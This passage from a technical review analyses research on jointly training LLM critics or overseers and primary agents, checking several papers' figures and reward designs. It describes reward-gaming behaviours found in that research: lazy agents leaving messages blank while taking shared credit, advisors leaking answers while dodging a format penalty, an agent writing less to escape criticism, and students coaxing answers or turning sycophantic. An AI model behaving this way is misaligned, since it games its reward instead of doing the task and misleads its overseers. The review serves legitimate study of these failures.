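with $\eta = 0.1$, which makes the higher rise worth 0.29 and the lower one 0.05.

But all eight critiques are about the same attempt, so $s_0$ cancels in GRPO, just as the unaided score does with a frozen student. The remaining term, $-\ln(1.1 - s_r)$, changes only the spacing between the new scores. Suppose three critiques lead to scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The simple reward gives advantages of −1.39, +0.46 and +0.93, and ECHO's gives −1.31, +0.18 and +1.12, which widens the gap between a perfect attempt and a nearly perfect one. When scores can only be 0 or 1, as in ALFWorld, the two rewards produce identical advantages.

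With the simple reward, Qwen3-4B lost 3.3 points on WebShop and 4.3 on SciWorld, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.2 and 2.0. The paper says the loss was larger on WebShop, where the agent is closer to a perfect score, but that is true only of Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's reward does seem to help, though not clearly for the reason given.

### The critic as leader

In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) wanted a critic to help an agent that failed too often to learn much from its own attempts. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with GRPO on 200 programming problems, 74% of its groups of four programs gave no learning signal, mostly because all four programs failed. Accuracy barely changed for about 600 steps. A useful critique makes some second attempts succeed, and the agent can learn from those.

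Their method, Bi-NAC (May 2026), treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's response into account. The critic is the leader and the agent is the follower. Let $J(\phi, \theta)$ be the chance of a right answer after revision when the critic has weights $\phi$ and the agent has weights $\theta$. The problem is

$$\max_\phi J(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta J(\phi, \theta).$$

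The critic should therefore be the one that achieves the highest $J$ once the agent has fully adapted to it. In most leader–follower games, the order of moves matters because the two sides have different objectives. Here both maximise the same $J$, so the solution is the critic–agent pair with the highest $J$. Treating the critic as leader can change how training reaches that solution but doesn't change the solution itself.

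Finding $\theta^*$ exactly would mean fully retraining the agent after every change to the critic. Bi-NAC instead maximises

$$J(\phi, \theta) + \lambda\left[J(\phi, \theta) - J(\phi, \theta^*(\phi))\right].$$

The bracket is zero when the agent has fully adapted and negative when it hasn't, so $\lambda$ sets a penalty for falling short.

The agent's update is an ordinary policy gradient. For a problem $x$, first answer $y_0$, critique $c$ and revision $y_1$, it follows the average of

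$$(1+\lambda)\,R(x, y_1)\,\nabla_\theta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c)\right].$$

Training makes both the first answer and the revision more likely whenever the revision is right, so a wrong first answer can be reinforced if the critic repairs it.

The critic's update is less ordinary. If $p_\theta(c)$ is the agent's chance of a right revision after critique $c$ of a given first answer, the critic is in effect rewarded with

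$$(1+\lambda)\,p_\theta(c) - \lambda\,p_{\theta^*}(c).$$

The subtraction can favour critiques that would help an adapted agent less, although Singh and colleagues want feedback that works well after the agent adapts. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and two critiques each give the current agent a 50% chance of success. A fully adapted agent would succeed 80% of the time after critique A and 60% after critique B. A then earns 0.2 and B earns 0.4, so the update favours B.

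In practice, the researchers replace $\theta^*$ with a recent checkpoint, a copy of the agent saved earlier in training. This copy is usually weaker than the current agent rather than stronger, which reverses the effect. If the older agent succeeded 40% of the time after A and 48% after B, A earns 0.60 and B earns 0.52. The critic now gets extra reward for critiques that the agent is learning to use, which may suit the researchers' aim better than the original formula does.

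### What joint training added on MATH-500

The main results are for the 1B Llama model on MATH-500. The untrained agent scored 26.2%, the agent trained alone with GRPO 36.6%, an agent with fixed feedback 39.6%, and Bi-NAC 46.6%. The paper describes the fixed feedback in one place as coming from an untrained language model, but its detailed comparison gives the same 39.6% for SCoRe, whose feedback is a generic message such as a request to think carefully. The 39.6% is therefore safer to read as the result of a second try than as the result of adding an untrained critic.

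The next table separates first answers from revisions. The first-answer figures come from subtracting the reported gain from the final accuracy.

| What was trained | First answer (%) | Gain from revision | Final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 25.8 | 9.6 | 35.4 |
| Critic only | 29.2 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Agent only, generic feedback (SCoRe) | 32.2 | 7.4 | 39.6 |
| Both, without the leader–follower term | 32.2 | 9.6 | 41.8 |
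| Both, with it (Bi-NAC) | 35.2 | 11.4 | 46.6 |

The comparison gives no sign that training only the critic helped. Final answers scored 2.6 points higher with the trained critic, but first answers scored 3.4 points higher, and the critic can't have affected those because the agent was frozen. The gain from revision therefore fell slightly. Random variation in 500 sampled answers could easily produce the 3.4-point difference in first answers.

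Joint training helped mostly by improving the agent's first answers. Compared with the untrained pair, Bi-NAC scored 9.4 points higher on first answers and gained only 1.8 points more from revision. Its first answers were no better than those of the agent trained alone with GRPO (35.2% against 36.6%). Most of its ten-point lead over that agent must therefore come from being allowed to revise, which added 9.6 points even for the untrained pair. The comparison lacks a GRPO-trained agent that revises after feedback from an untrained critic.

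Bi-NAC and the 36.6% agent also use different amounts of computation. Bi-NAC uses two 1B models and generates three texts per problem, whereas the agent is one model giving one answer. Singh and colleagues also compare Bi-NAC with a 3B agent trained by GRPO, which scored 41.4%. They report that Bi-NAC took 16.5 hours to train, compared with 18.5 for the 3B agent, and used 5,120 tokens per sample, compared with 16,384. However, an appendix gives the same 18.5 hours for a 1B GRPO model, so it isn't clear which model they timed. Comparing Bi-NAC with a majority vote among several GRPO answers would be a simpler test of whether the critic is a better use of the extra computation.

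The final score is also somewhat uncertain, since a table of model pairings gives 44.6% for what appears to be the same pair of Llama models. The paper's other evidence of better critiques comes from a language-model judge, which rated Bi-NAC's feedback 4.2 out of 5 and the untrained critic's 2.1. The judge's prompt labels each piece of feedback with the name of the method that produced it, so the ratings weren't blind.

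A test with Qwen3-1.7B avoids the problem of different first answers by giving both systems the same ones, which scored 62.4%. After one revision, the untrained system reached 65.6% and Bi-NAC reached 70.2%. Further revisions added little, and Bi-NAC peaked at 71.6% after two. This is better evidence that the trained pair revises well, though it doesn't separate the critic's contribution from the agent's.

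A single 1B Llama model acting as both overseer and primary agent scored 46.8% on MATH-500, matching the two-model system, which weakens the case for a separate overseer.

### Rewarding advice the agent can follow

Bi-NAC and ECHO reward a critique based on the score that follows it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* bases the reward on more than that score, because an agent can improve its answer while ignoring the critique, or fail to carry out good advice.

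The researchers first varied the size of each model without training either one. When a 32B Qwen3 critic replaced an 8B one, a judge rated its critiques 0.13 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the 8B agent's adherence to them fell by 0.22 points. The improvement in the agent's writing grew by only 0.09 points. Giving the same critiques to a 32B agent raised adherence by 1.0 points and the improvement by 0.31.

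In one example, a martial-arts story, the smaller critic asked for a former rival and a stronger mentor, and the 8B agent added both. The larger critic asked the agent to rework the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue together. The larger critic got a higher quality rating, but the agent added a few isolated details and left the rival out of the climax. The larger critic may have been right about the story but given feedback that didn't suit this agent.

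Their reward, TAIScore, comes from a judge model, gpt-oss-120B, that reads the instruction, the first response, the critique and the revision together. It rates four things:

- whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness
- whether the agent followed it
- whether the part it addressed improved
- whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the instruction

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and only that score is the reward. To check that the reward doesn't depend too heavily on one judge, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions. The two judges agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that neither scored as a tie.

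Each round has two steps. First, the agent stays fixed while the critic writes four critiques of each response, and GRPO updates the critic using the four TAIScores. Then the critic stays fixed while the agent revises its responses to a new set of prompts. Another judge compares each revision with the original without seeing the critique, and the program keeps 2,000 pairs in which the revision won. The agent trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The DPO prompt contains only the original instruction, so the agent learns to write something closer to the revision on its first try.

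The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores on WritingBench, first when it revised with each critic's help and then when it wrote without help after DPO training.

| Critic | Revision with critique | First try after agent training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | – |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| 8B, rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| 8B, rewarded for outcome gain | 74.44 | 75.63 |
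| 8B, rewarded with TAIScore | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| 8B, TAIScore, three rounds | – | 76.72 |

Before any training, the agent's first attempts scored 72.33. The critique-quality reward rates the critique alone, and the outcome-gain reward measures only whether the revision is better than the original. TAIScore beat both, but its lead over outcome gain shrank from 0.67 points during revision to 0.33 after the agent was trained. The reported error margins cover only repeated sampling from one trained agent, so a difference this small might not recur if the training were repeated. Part of TAIScore's advantage may come from its finer scale, since the outcome-gain judge could give only three values (worse, equal or better).

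The choice of critic affected the trained agents less than it affected the revisions. Critiques from the four critics improved revisions by 1.5 to 2.8 points, while the trained agents all gained between 2.9 and 3.6. Much of the agents' gain may come from selecting only successful revisions. The experiment can't measure how much, because it has no control agent trained on successful revisions written without a critique.

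### Three rounds against one

The last row of the table directly compares a critic that keeps changing with one that stops. Three rounds of co-evolution scored 0.76 points higher than a single round. Three rounds also did better on the other benchmarks, including research reports, where the share of expected key points covered rose from 75.2% to 76.1%. Human raters preferred the three-round agent's writing on 36 of 50 prompts and the single-round agent's on five, which suggests a bigger difference than the scores do.

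Both versions used 6,000 prompts for the critic and 6,000 pairs for the agent. But the single-round agent trained once, on pairs the original agent wrote, while the three-round agent wrote new pairs after each update. New pairs may help by themselves, because they show the agent how to improve on what it writes now. Updating the agent three times with a fixed critic would test this. Without that test, the result is stronger evidence for repeated training than for updating the critic.

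### Keeping the gain when the critique is gone

An agent that solves a problem after reading a critique may fail on the same problem without the critique. Training the agent on its successful revisions doesn't necessarily fix this, because it had the critique when it wrote them, so the training could just make it better at following critiques.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, address this by deleting the critique from the prompt and adjusting how much the agent learns from each token of the revision. For a question $q$ and critique $c$, the weight on token $y_t$ is

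$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid q, c, y_{<t})},$$

up to a maximum value. If a token has a 60% probability with the critique and 45% without it, its weight is 0.75. If it has 90% with the critique and 1% without, its weight is about 0.01. The agent therefore learns mainly from steps it might have taken unaided.

This weighting keeps the update close to what the agent can already do, but the agent then learns least from the tokens the critique changed most. If the critique supplies an idea the agent would almost never have had, the weight on that idea is close to zero. A strong KL penalty on a teacher involves the same tradeoff, making the help easier to learn from but limiting how much the agent can improve. The weights are also only a partial correction. An exact correction would multiply the ratios across the whole attempt, which would produce extremely large or small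 weights for long texts.

In ICRL, one model acts as both agent and critic. The critic writes only after a failure and receives a reward of 1 if the next attempt succeeds, or the change in score otherwise. GRPO computes advantages separately for the two roles, since a solution and a critique aren't comparable.

The main tests give the agent no critique, so they measure what it retained from training. In May 2026, Lin and colleagues reported that Qwen3-8B averaged 75.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with joint training, compared with 68.3% with GRPO and 73.3% with Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that also learns from critiques. The corresponding averages across shopping, household and search tasks were 57.8%, 52.8% and 56.6%.

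Most of ICRL's improvement over GRPO didn't depend on the token weights. Averaged over household tasks, shopping, search and mathematics, GRPO scored 63.8% and ICRL scored 69.8%. Without the weights, ICRL scored 67.8%, so four of the six points remained. Those four probably come from training on attempts that succeeded because of a critique, though the experiment doesn't isolate this.

The average weight started below 1 and rose during training. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was absorbing the critiques. The average would also rise if the agent started ignoring them, because a critique that changes nothing leaves every ratio at 1. The better scores without critiques count against that explanation, but the ratio alone can't rule it out.

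Critiques still helped the trained agent at test time, raising its success from 90.5% to 95.0% on ALFWorld and from 76.0% to 78.5% on WebShop, so it had not absorbed everything they offered. Untrained critics with 20 and 32 billion parameters did about as well but wrote much longer critiques, averaging 922 and 527 tokens on ALFWorld, compared with 57 for ICRL's critic. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself, since an agent trained with GRPO alone also improved when it simply tried again, though more gradually. That agent was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques.

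### Paying a coach for what the player keeps

ICRL and TAIScore train the agent to keep the improvements it gets from critiques, but neither rewards the critic for helping it do so. The critic's reward depends on the agent's next attempt, which the agent makes with access to the critique. A critique that only fixes one answer can therefore receive as much reward as one that explains a general method.

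CPMöbius, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CPMöbius*, introduced in February, measures the lasting gain. Its overseer, the coach, writes mathematics problems instead of advice, and the primary agent, called the player, trains on them. In each round:

1. The coach writes a batch of problems.
2. The player answers each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The program replaces any problem on which fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the answers match the label.
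3. GRPO updates the player, rewarding answers that match the label.
4. The updated player takes a fixed validation test, and its accuracy is compared with its accuracy before the update.
5. The coach is updated with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

The coach's reward for problem $i$ is

$$R_i^{\text{coach}} = R_i^{\text{player}} \times \Delta_t,$$

where $R_i^{\text{player}}$ is the share of the player's answers that matched the label and $\Delta_t$ is the change in validation accuracy. Suppose a batch contains problems with 30% and 80% agreement. If validation accuracy rises by two percentage points, they earn 0.006 and 0.016. If it falls by two points, they lose the same amounts.

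The whole batch shares one $\Delta_t$, so the coach's reward doesn't show which problem improved the player. In a successful round, the easier problem gets more credit even if the harder one caused the improvement. Useful problems can be identified only over many rounds. $\Delta_t$ is also noisy. If the validation test had 100 questions and the player answered each once with a 50% chance of success, the standard error of the change could be about seven percentage points. A whole training run raised average accuracy by less than that, so the effect of one update would be hard to detect.

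The labels can also be wrong, because most of the player's answers may share the same mistake. Training on too many wrong labels should eventually lower accuracy on the validation test, so the test serves as a check. But the test needs correct answers, and the coach first trained on 4,000 existing examples, so the paper's term "data-free" applies only to the problems used after that initial training.

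CPMöbius raised the average accuracy of its player, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, by 4.9 points overall and by 5.4 points on benchmarks unrelated to the validation test. Its lead over earlier methods is unclear because the paper is inconsistent. According to the abstract, CPMöbius beat RENT by 1.5 points overall and R-Zero by 4.2 points on the unrelated benchmarks. According to the introduction, those numbers are RENT's and R-Zero's own gains, which would make CPMöbius's leads 3.4 and 1.2 points.

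An ordinary improvement reward compares a frozen agent's success with and without help. CPMöbius compares the agent's unaided success before and after a weight update. In the earlier example, stating the answer raised a frozen student's success from 20% to 98%, but the whole gain disappears when the message is removed. If the student trains on that answer and is then tested on different problems, the answer may not help at all. Testing after a weight update therefore removes much of the reward for leakage without a judge, as long as the overseer never sees the test problems.

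Li and colleagues' reward takes far more compute than an ordinary improvement reward. The ordinary reward scores each message after a few attempts, while theirs gives one score for a whole batch, after a training step and a full test. Their method also requires access to the agent's weights, and it is hard to return the agent to its earlier state to try a different lesson. Joint training has its own failures too, which complicate the choice of which model to freeze.

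## Choosing which model to freeze

Researchers can train the overseer with the primary agent frozen, train the primary agent with the overseer frozen, or train both.

| | Freeze the primary agent | Freeze the overseer | Train both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning problem | Stable, because the agent reacts to a given message in the same way throughout | Stable, because the overseer reacts to a given attempt in the same way throughout | Less stable, especially if both change at once |
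| Access to weights | Overseer's only | Primary agent's only | Both models' |
| Training compute | Both models generate text, and one updates | Both models generate text, and one updates | Both models generate text, and both update |
| Where the new skill resides | In the overseer | In the primary agent | In either or both |
| Risk of fitting one partner's quirks | The overseer may suit only this agent | The agent may suit only this overseer | Each may suit only the other |

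A model that fits its partner's quirks learns habits that work with that partner but not with others. For example, if a primary agent tends to ignore the end of a long critique, its critic may learn to put everything important in the first sentence. That habit does no harm with a different agent, but other habits might.

### Two models that keep missing each other

A learning problem is stationary if the same action in the same situation always has the same chance of success. If the partner model is also learning, those chances change during training, so the problem is non-stationary.

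Suppose an advisor can write a short hint or a full plan, and the primary agent can follow the text literally or use it to develop its own approach. Both models receive the same reward, the agent's success rate:

| | Agent follows literally | Agent develops its own approach |
|---|---|---|
| Short hint | 20% | 60% |
| Full plan | 80% | 30% |

The advisor starts by giving short hints, which the agent follows literally. In the first step, the advisor switches to full plans because they work best with a literal agent, while the agent starts developing its own approach because that works best with short hints. Each has adapted to the other's previous behavior, and they succeed only 30% of the time. In the second step, the advisor returns to short hints and the agent returns to following them literally, so success falls back to 20%.

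Training the models one at a time breaks this cycle, but the result depends on which one learns first. If the agent stays frozen while the advisor learns, the advisor switches to full plans and success rises to 80%. Changing the agent after that would not improve success further. If the agent learns first, it develops its own approach and success rises to only 60%. The pair then stays at 60% because neither model can improve by changing alone.

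In practice, training updates change probabilities gradually instead of switching a model between two behaviours. With a shared reward and small enough steps, simultaneous updates also raise the average success rate, because both models follow the gradient of the same objective. The cycle is a risk when updates are large or use old data.

### ReMA's advisor and agent take turns

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, March 2025) trains an advisor and a primary agent in alternation. The advisor reads a problem and writes a plan, and the agent writes the solution. Both start as copies of the same model. While one learns, the other stays frozen, so each phase of training is stationary.

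The agent's reward is 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 for a wrong answer that isn't in that format. The advisor's reward is the average correctness of the agent's answers, minus 1 if the plan contains a formatted final answer. This penalty discourages the simplest kind of leakage, but an advisor could avoid the penalty by stating the answer without the formatting.

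The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks. All the trained systems learned from the same 7,500 problems.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.05 | 35.89 | 50.24 |
| One model that answers directly | 25.45 | 33.32 | 50.48 |
| One model that plans, then answers | 25.58 | 35.55 | 50.84 |
| ReMA | 26.73 | 36.97 | 53.09 |

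The third row is the most useful comparison, because that model also writes a plan before it answers. ReMA beats it by 1.2 to 2.3 points. With Qwen, almost all of the lead comes from three more correct answers on AIME 2024 and two more on AMC 2023, another small competition test. When the models judged which of two responses was better, ReMA beat every baseline on average with Llama 3.1, but the Qwen pair scored 70.22%, below both single models (71.15% and 72.44%). Wan and colleagues' claim that ReMA beat every baseline on average in this task therefore does not hold for Qwen.

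In one smaller experiment, the advisor had to choose between breaking the problem into parts, rewriting it and adding nothing. An 8-billion-parameter advisor learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem. A 1-billion-parameter advisor soon added nothing every time, apparently because that was the easiest way to avoid penalties for bad formatting.

ReMA also has a version in which the advisor and agent exchange several messages. The two roles share one set of weights, so each update changes both. Accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70% with some limits on the number and length of messages, but with others the model ended up repeating itself or writing empty replies.

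### Lazy agents

Zhang, Li and colleagues examined this multi-turn version in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (November 2025). They found that the primary agent often became what they call a lazy agent, leaving its messages blank or only summarising what the overseer had written, while the overseer solved the problem. This resembles leakage, since the overseer does the primary agent's work, but here both models learned to behave this way.

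Laziness can be measured by blocking the model's attention to one message and calculating how much the probabilities of the next message change. If they change little, the message has little influence. Before training, both roles had substantial influence. During ReMA's training, the advisor's influence grew and the agent's fell almost to zero. After about 150 updates, the reward collapsed to zero.

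A shared reward makes laziness possible because every message in a successful conversation gets the same credit, even a blank one. Zhang and colleagues also attribute laziness to the way ReMA divides each conversation's update by its number of turns, $T$, to keep long conversations from dominating. If two conversations begin the same way and both succeed with an advantage of +1, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn conversation and 1/6 in a six-turn one. Training therefore more strongly reinforces the choice that led to the shorter conversation, and conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training.

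The paper claims that this bias also favours short conversations when both fail, but its formula implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, the weights are −1/2 and −1/6, so training discourages the shorter conversation more. If short and long conversations succeed equally often, the effects from successes and failures cancel on average. The division by $T$ may still contribute to laziness, but the argument doesn't show that it must.

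Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, has three parts:

- It removes the division by $T$.
- It rewards messages that influence the next one. To reduce noise, it averages the influence of messages with nearly the same meaning across different conversations.
- It lets the agent discard its own earlier messages and start again from the advisor's instructions. The agent earns a reward if hiding those messages makes a right final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable.

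The influence formula appears to contain a misprint. It takes the next message's log-probability with the earlier message hidden and subtracts its log-probability with that message visible, so a useful message gets a negative score. Adding that score to the advantage, as the paper describes, would reward laziness. Even with the sign corrected, the score measures only influence, because a misleading instruction can change the next message as much as a good one. The reward for right answers, which has ten times the weight, has to distinguish good instructions from misleading ones.

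With Dr. MAMR, the influence of both roles rose during training. The next table gives average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| One agent, with GRPO | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.43 | 62.49 |

In these results, joint training did worse than training one agent alone until the researchers dealt with laziness. Each part of their fix seems to help. With all the parts in place, the 7B model's accuracy on OlympiadBench was 52.3%. It fell to 47.9% when they restored the division by $T$, to 45.3% when they removed the influence reward, and to 50.6% when they removed restarts.

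The comparison with ReMA is less reliable than it looks. Four of the seven scores behind ReMA's 7B average match the scores in ReMA's own paper to two decimal places. Those scores came from a version of ReMA that writes a single plan and answer, and that was trained on different problems than Dr. MAMR. If Zhang and colleagues copied them, part of Dr. MAMR's lead may come from its training data. Dr. MAMR also learned when to restart by training on examples prepared with GPT-4o, and the description of the GRPO baseline doesn't mention similar help.

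### A critic that wins when the agent fails

A model can gain from laziness only when it shares in its partner's success. In *RLAC* (November 2025), the critic and the primary agent have opposed rewards. The agent writes a short biography or a program. The critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date or an input that the program can't handle, and an external validator checks the claim. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the agent gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

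For a task $s$, an output $a$ and a requirement $c$ chosen by the critic, let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if the output meets the requirement. Training looks for

$$\max_{\pi^g} \min_{\pi^c} \mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)],$$

where $\pi^g$ is the agent and $\pi^c$ is the critic. A perfect critic would always find a fault if there were one, so the agent could win only by meeting every requirement. Unlike an improvement reward, this one gives the critic a reason to report faults that the agent can't fix, as long as the validator can confirm them.

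With Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies, RLAC needed about 77,000 checks, while a method that checked every fact needed about 439,000. The RLAC biographies were also slightly more accurate, with 88.9% of the stated facts correct compared with 86.7%.

The researchers also trained the agent against a frozen critic, so this is one of the few direct comparisons of freezing the overseer with training both models. The biographies in this test seem to come from Qwen3-4B, since the scores before training match that model's.

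| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

With the frozen critic, the agent wrote slightly more accurate biographies, but they contained fewer facts because it had learned to avoid criticism partly by writing less. With a trained critic, it wrote 3.8 more correct facts and 1.1 more wrong ones per biography. Most readers would probably prefer that, though someone who wanted as few errors as possible might not.

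The frozen critic also lost its ability to find errors. By the end, about 81% of the facts it challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. Roughly 82% of all facts in the test biographies were correct, so the frozen critic was doing little better than choosing facts at random.

On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. Some decline is natural as programs improve, but the trained critic's share stayed above 39% against an agent that did slightly better. This is more direct evidence than ECHO's plot of changing mistakes that a critic can become outdated as the agent changes. However, the agent solved only two more of the 164 HumanEval problems with the trained critic than with the frozen one (93.3% versus 92.1%).

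Opposed rewards prevent one kind of laziness but make non-stationarity harder to escape. In the earlier example, small training steps would increase both models' rewards. Here, a gain for one model is a loss for the other, so training can cycle indefinitely. The critic might focus on dates until the agent gets them right, then switch to names while the agent starts getting dates wrong again. The method also depends on accurate verdicts from the validator. When the researchers replaced those verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the untrained agent's.

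### Freezing the teacher instead

Two Google DeepMind papers from February 2026 reverse the usual arrangement by training only the student. The teacher sees privileged information, such as the right answer or the results of software tests. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) and *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) use very similar methods.

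The student attempts a problem, the teacher comments on a wrong answer, and the student tries again. If the student finds the right answer within the turn limit, the whole conversation earns a reward. Cook and colleagues allowed four turns and gave smaller rewards for later successes. The teacher can be a copy of the student's original model because the privileged information allows it to make useful comments.

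Both projects aimed to make the student better at using feedback in general, so they trained students on mathematics and tested them on other tasks. For comparison, they also tested students that had learned from single attempts without a teacher. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Student | Before training | Single-attempt training | Training with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
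| Mathematics, question revealed in pieces | Gemma 3 12B | 62.7 | 63.7 | 69.9 |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

In the first test, from Cook and colleagues, the user gives one more piece of the question each turn. When the student received the whole question at once, the two kinds of training did about equally well (94.4% and 94.1%), so the advantage comes from handling the conversation. What their students learned in mathematics also carried over to programming, and vice versa. In the other three tests, from Klissarov and colleagues, the student still had a teacher. Linguini accounts for two thirds of the total gain.

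Klissarov and colleagues then tried ten tasks with no teacher, including poker, mazes and word games. Training with feedback beat both alternatives on seven. The averages printed in the paper don't match its individual scores, but the average gain over the untrained student is about five points whichever figures are used. Three tasks account for more than four fifths of that gain, and the trained student did worse than the untrained one on two others.

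The student's performance doesn't seem to depend much on which teacher it trained with. When Cook and colleagues trained students with stronger teachers and then tested them all with the same ordinary one, the choice of training teacher made little difference. A stronger teacher at test time helped much more. The student learns how to use feedback, but it still needs the teacher to supply the information.

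Klissarov and colleagues tried to remove that dependence as well. They also trained the student to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the privileged information, then had it criticise its own attempts. The student did better this way than with the privileged teacher, which suggests that it can learn some of the overseer's skill.

Freezing the teacher stops it from learning to disclose answers, but the student can still learn to coax them out. Klissarov and colleagues detected disclosed solutions in only 0.3% of cases, but they report that figure for students before this training, so it doesn't rule out coaxing by trained students. The student may also become too deferential, because the teacher knows the right answer during training and the student has little reason to learn when to reject feedback. Klissarov and colleagues raise the possibility that such training encourages sycophancy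 and leave it to later work. Testing the student with a teacher that is sometimes wrong would help to settle the question.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison of the three choices would use the same training problems and examples, the same training compute, and the same number of attempts and the same help at test time. Testing only with the overseer present favours a frozen agent, while testing only without it favours a trained agent, which keeps what it learned.

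| Comparison | Training data | Training compute | Attempts at test time | Help at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues: ReMA against one model that plans first | Same | Not matched | Same | Separate advisor for ReMA only |
| Zhang and colleagues: Dr. MAMR against GRPO | Extra examples for Dr. MAMR | Not matched | One conversation against one answer | Advisor for Dr. MAMR only |
| *RLAC*: trained against frozen critic | Same | Extra updates for the trained critic | Same | None for either |
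| Cook and colleagues: feedback against single attempts | Same | Roughly matched | Same | Same teacher for both |

Cook and colleagues come closest to meeting all four conditions. They gave one version of single-attempt training four times as many samples per problem, to match the amount of text generated in their four-turn conversations. This version did about as well as four-turn training on the first attempt but fell further behind with each round of feedback. The teacher was frozen in both cases, though, so the result doesn't help decide which model to freeze. *RLAC* addresses that choice for only two of the three options. Critique-RL's comparison with a directly trained agent matched the number of texts generated at test time, but Bi-NAC's main comparison did not.

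None of these projects compares all three choices under equal conditions. Researchers could do so by starting with the same two models and training the overseer, the agent or both on the same problems with the same amount of computation. They could then test each agent with and without its overseer, allowing the same number of revisions each time. The results without the overseer would show how much the agent had learned. Pairing agents with overseers from other runs would show how much of each gain depended on the specific pairing.
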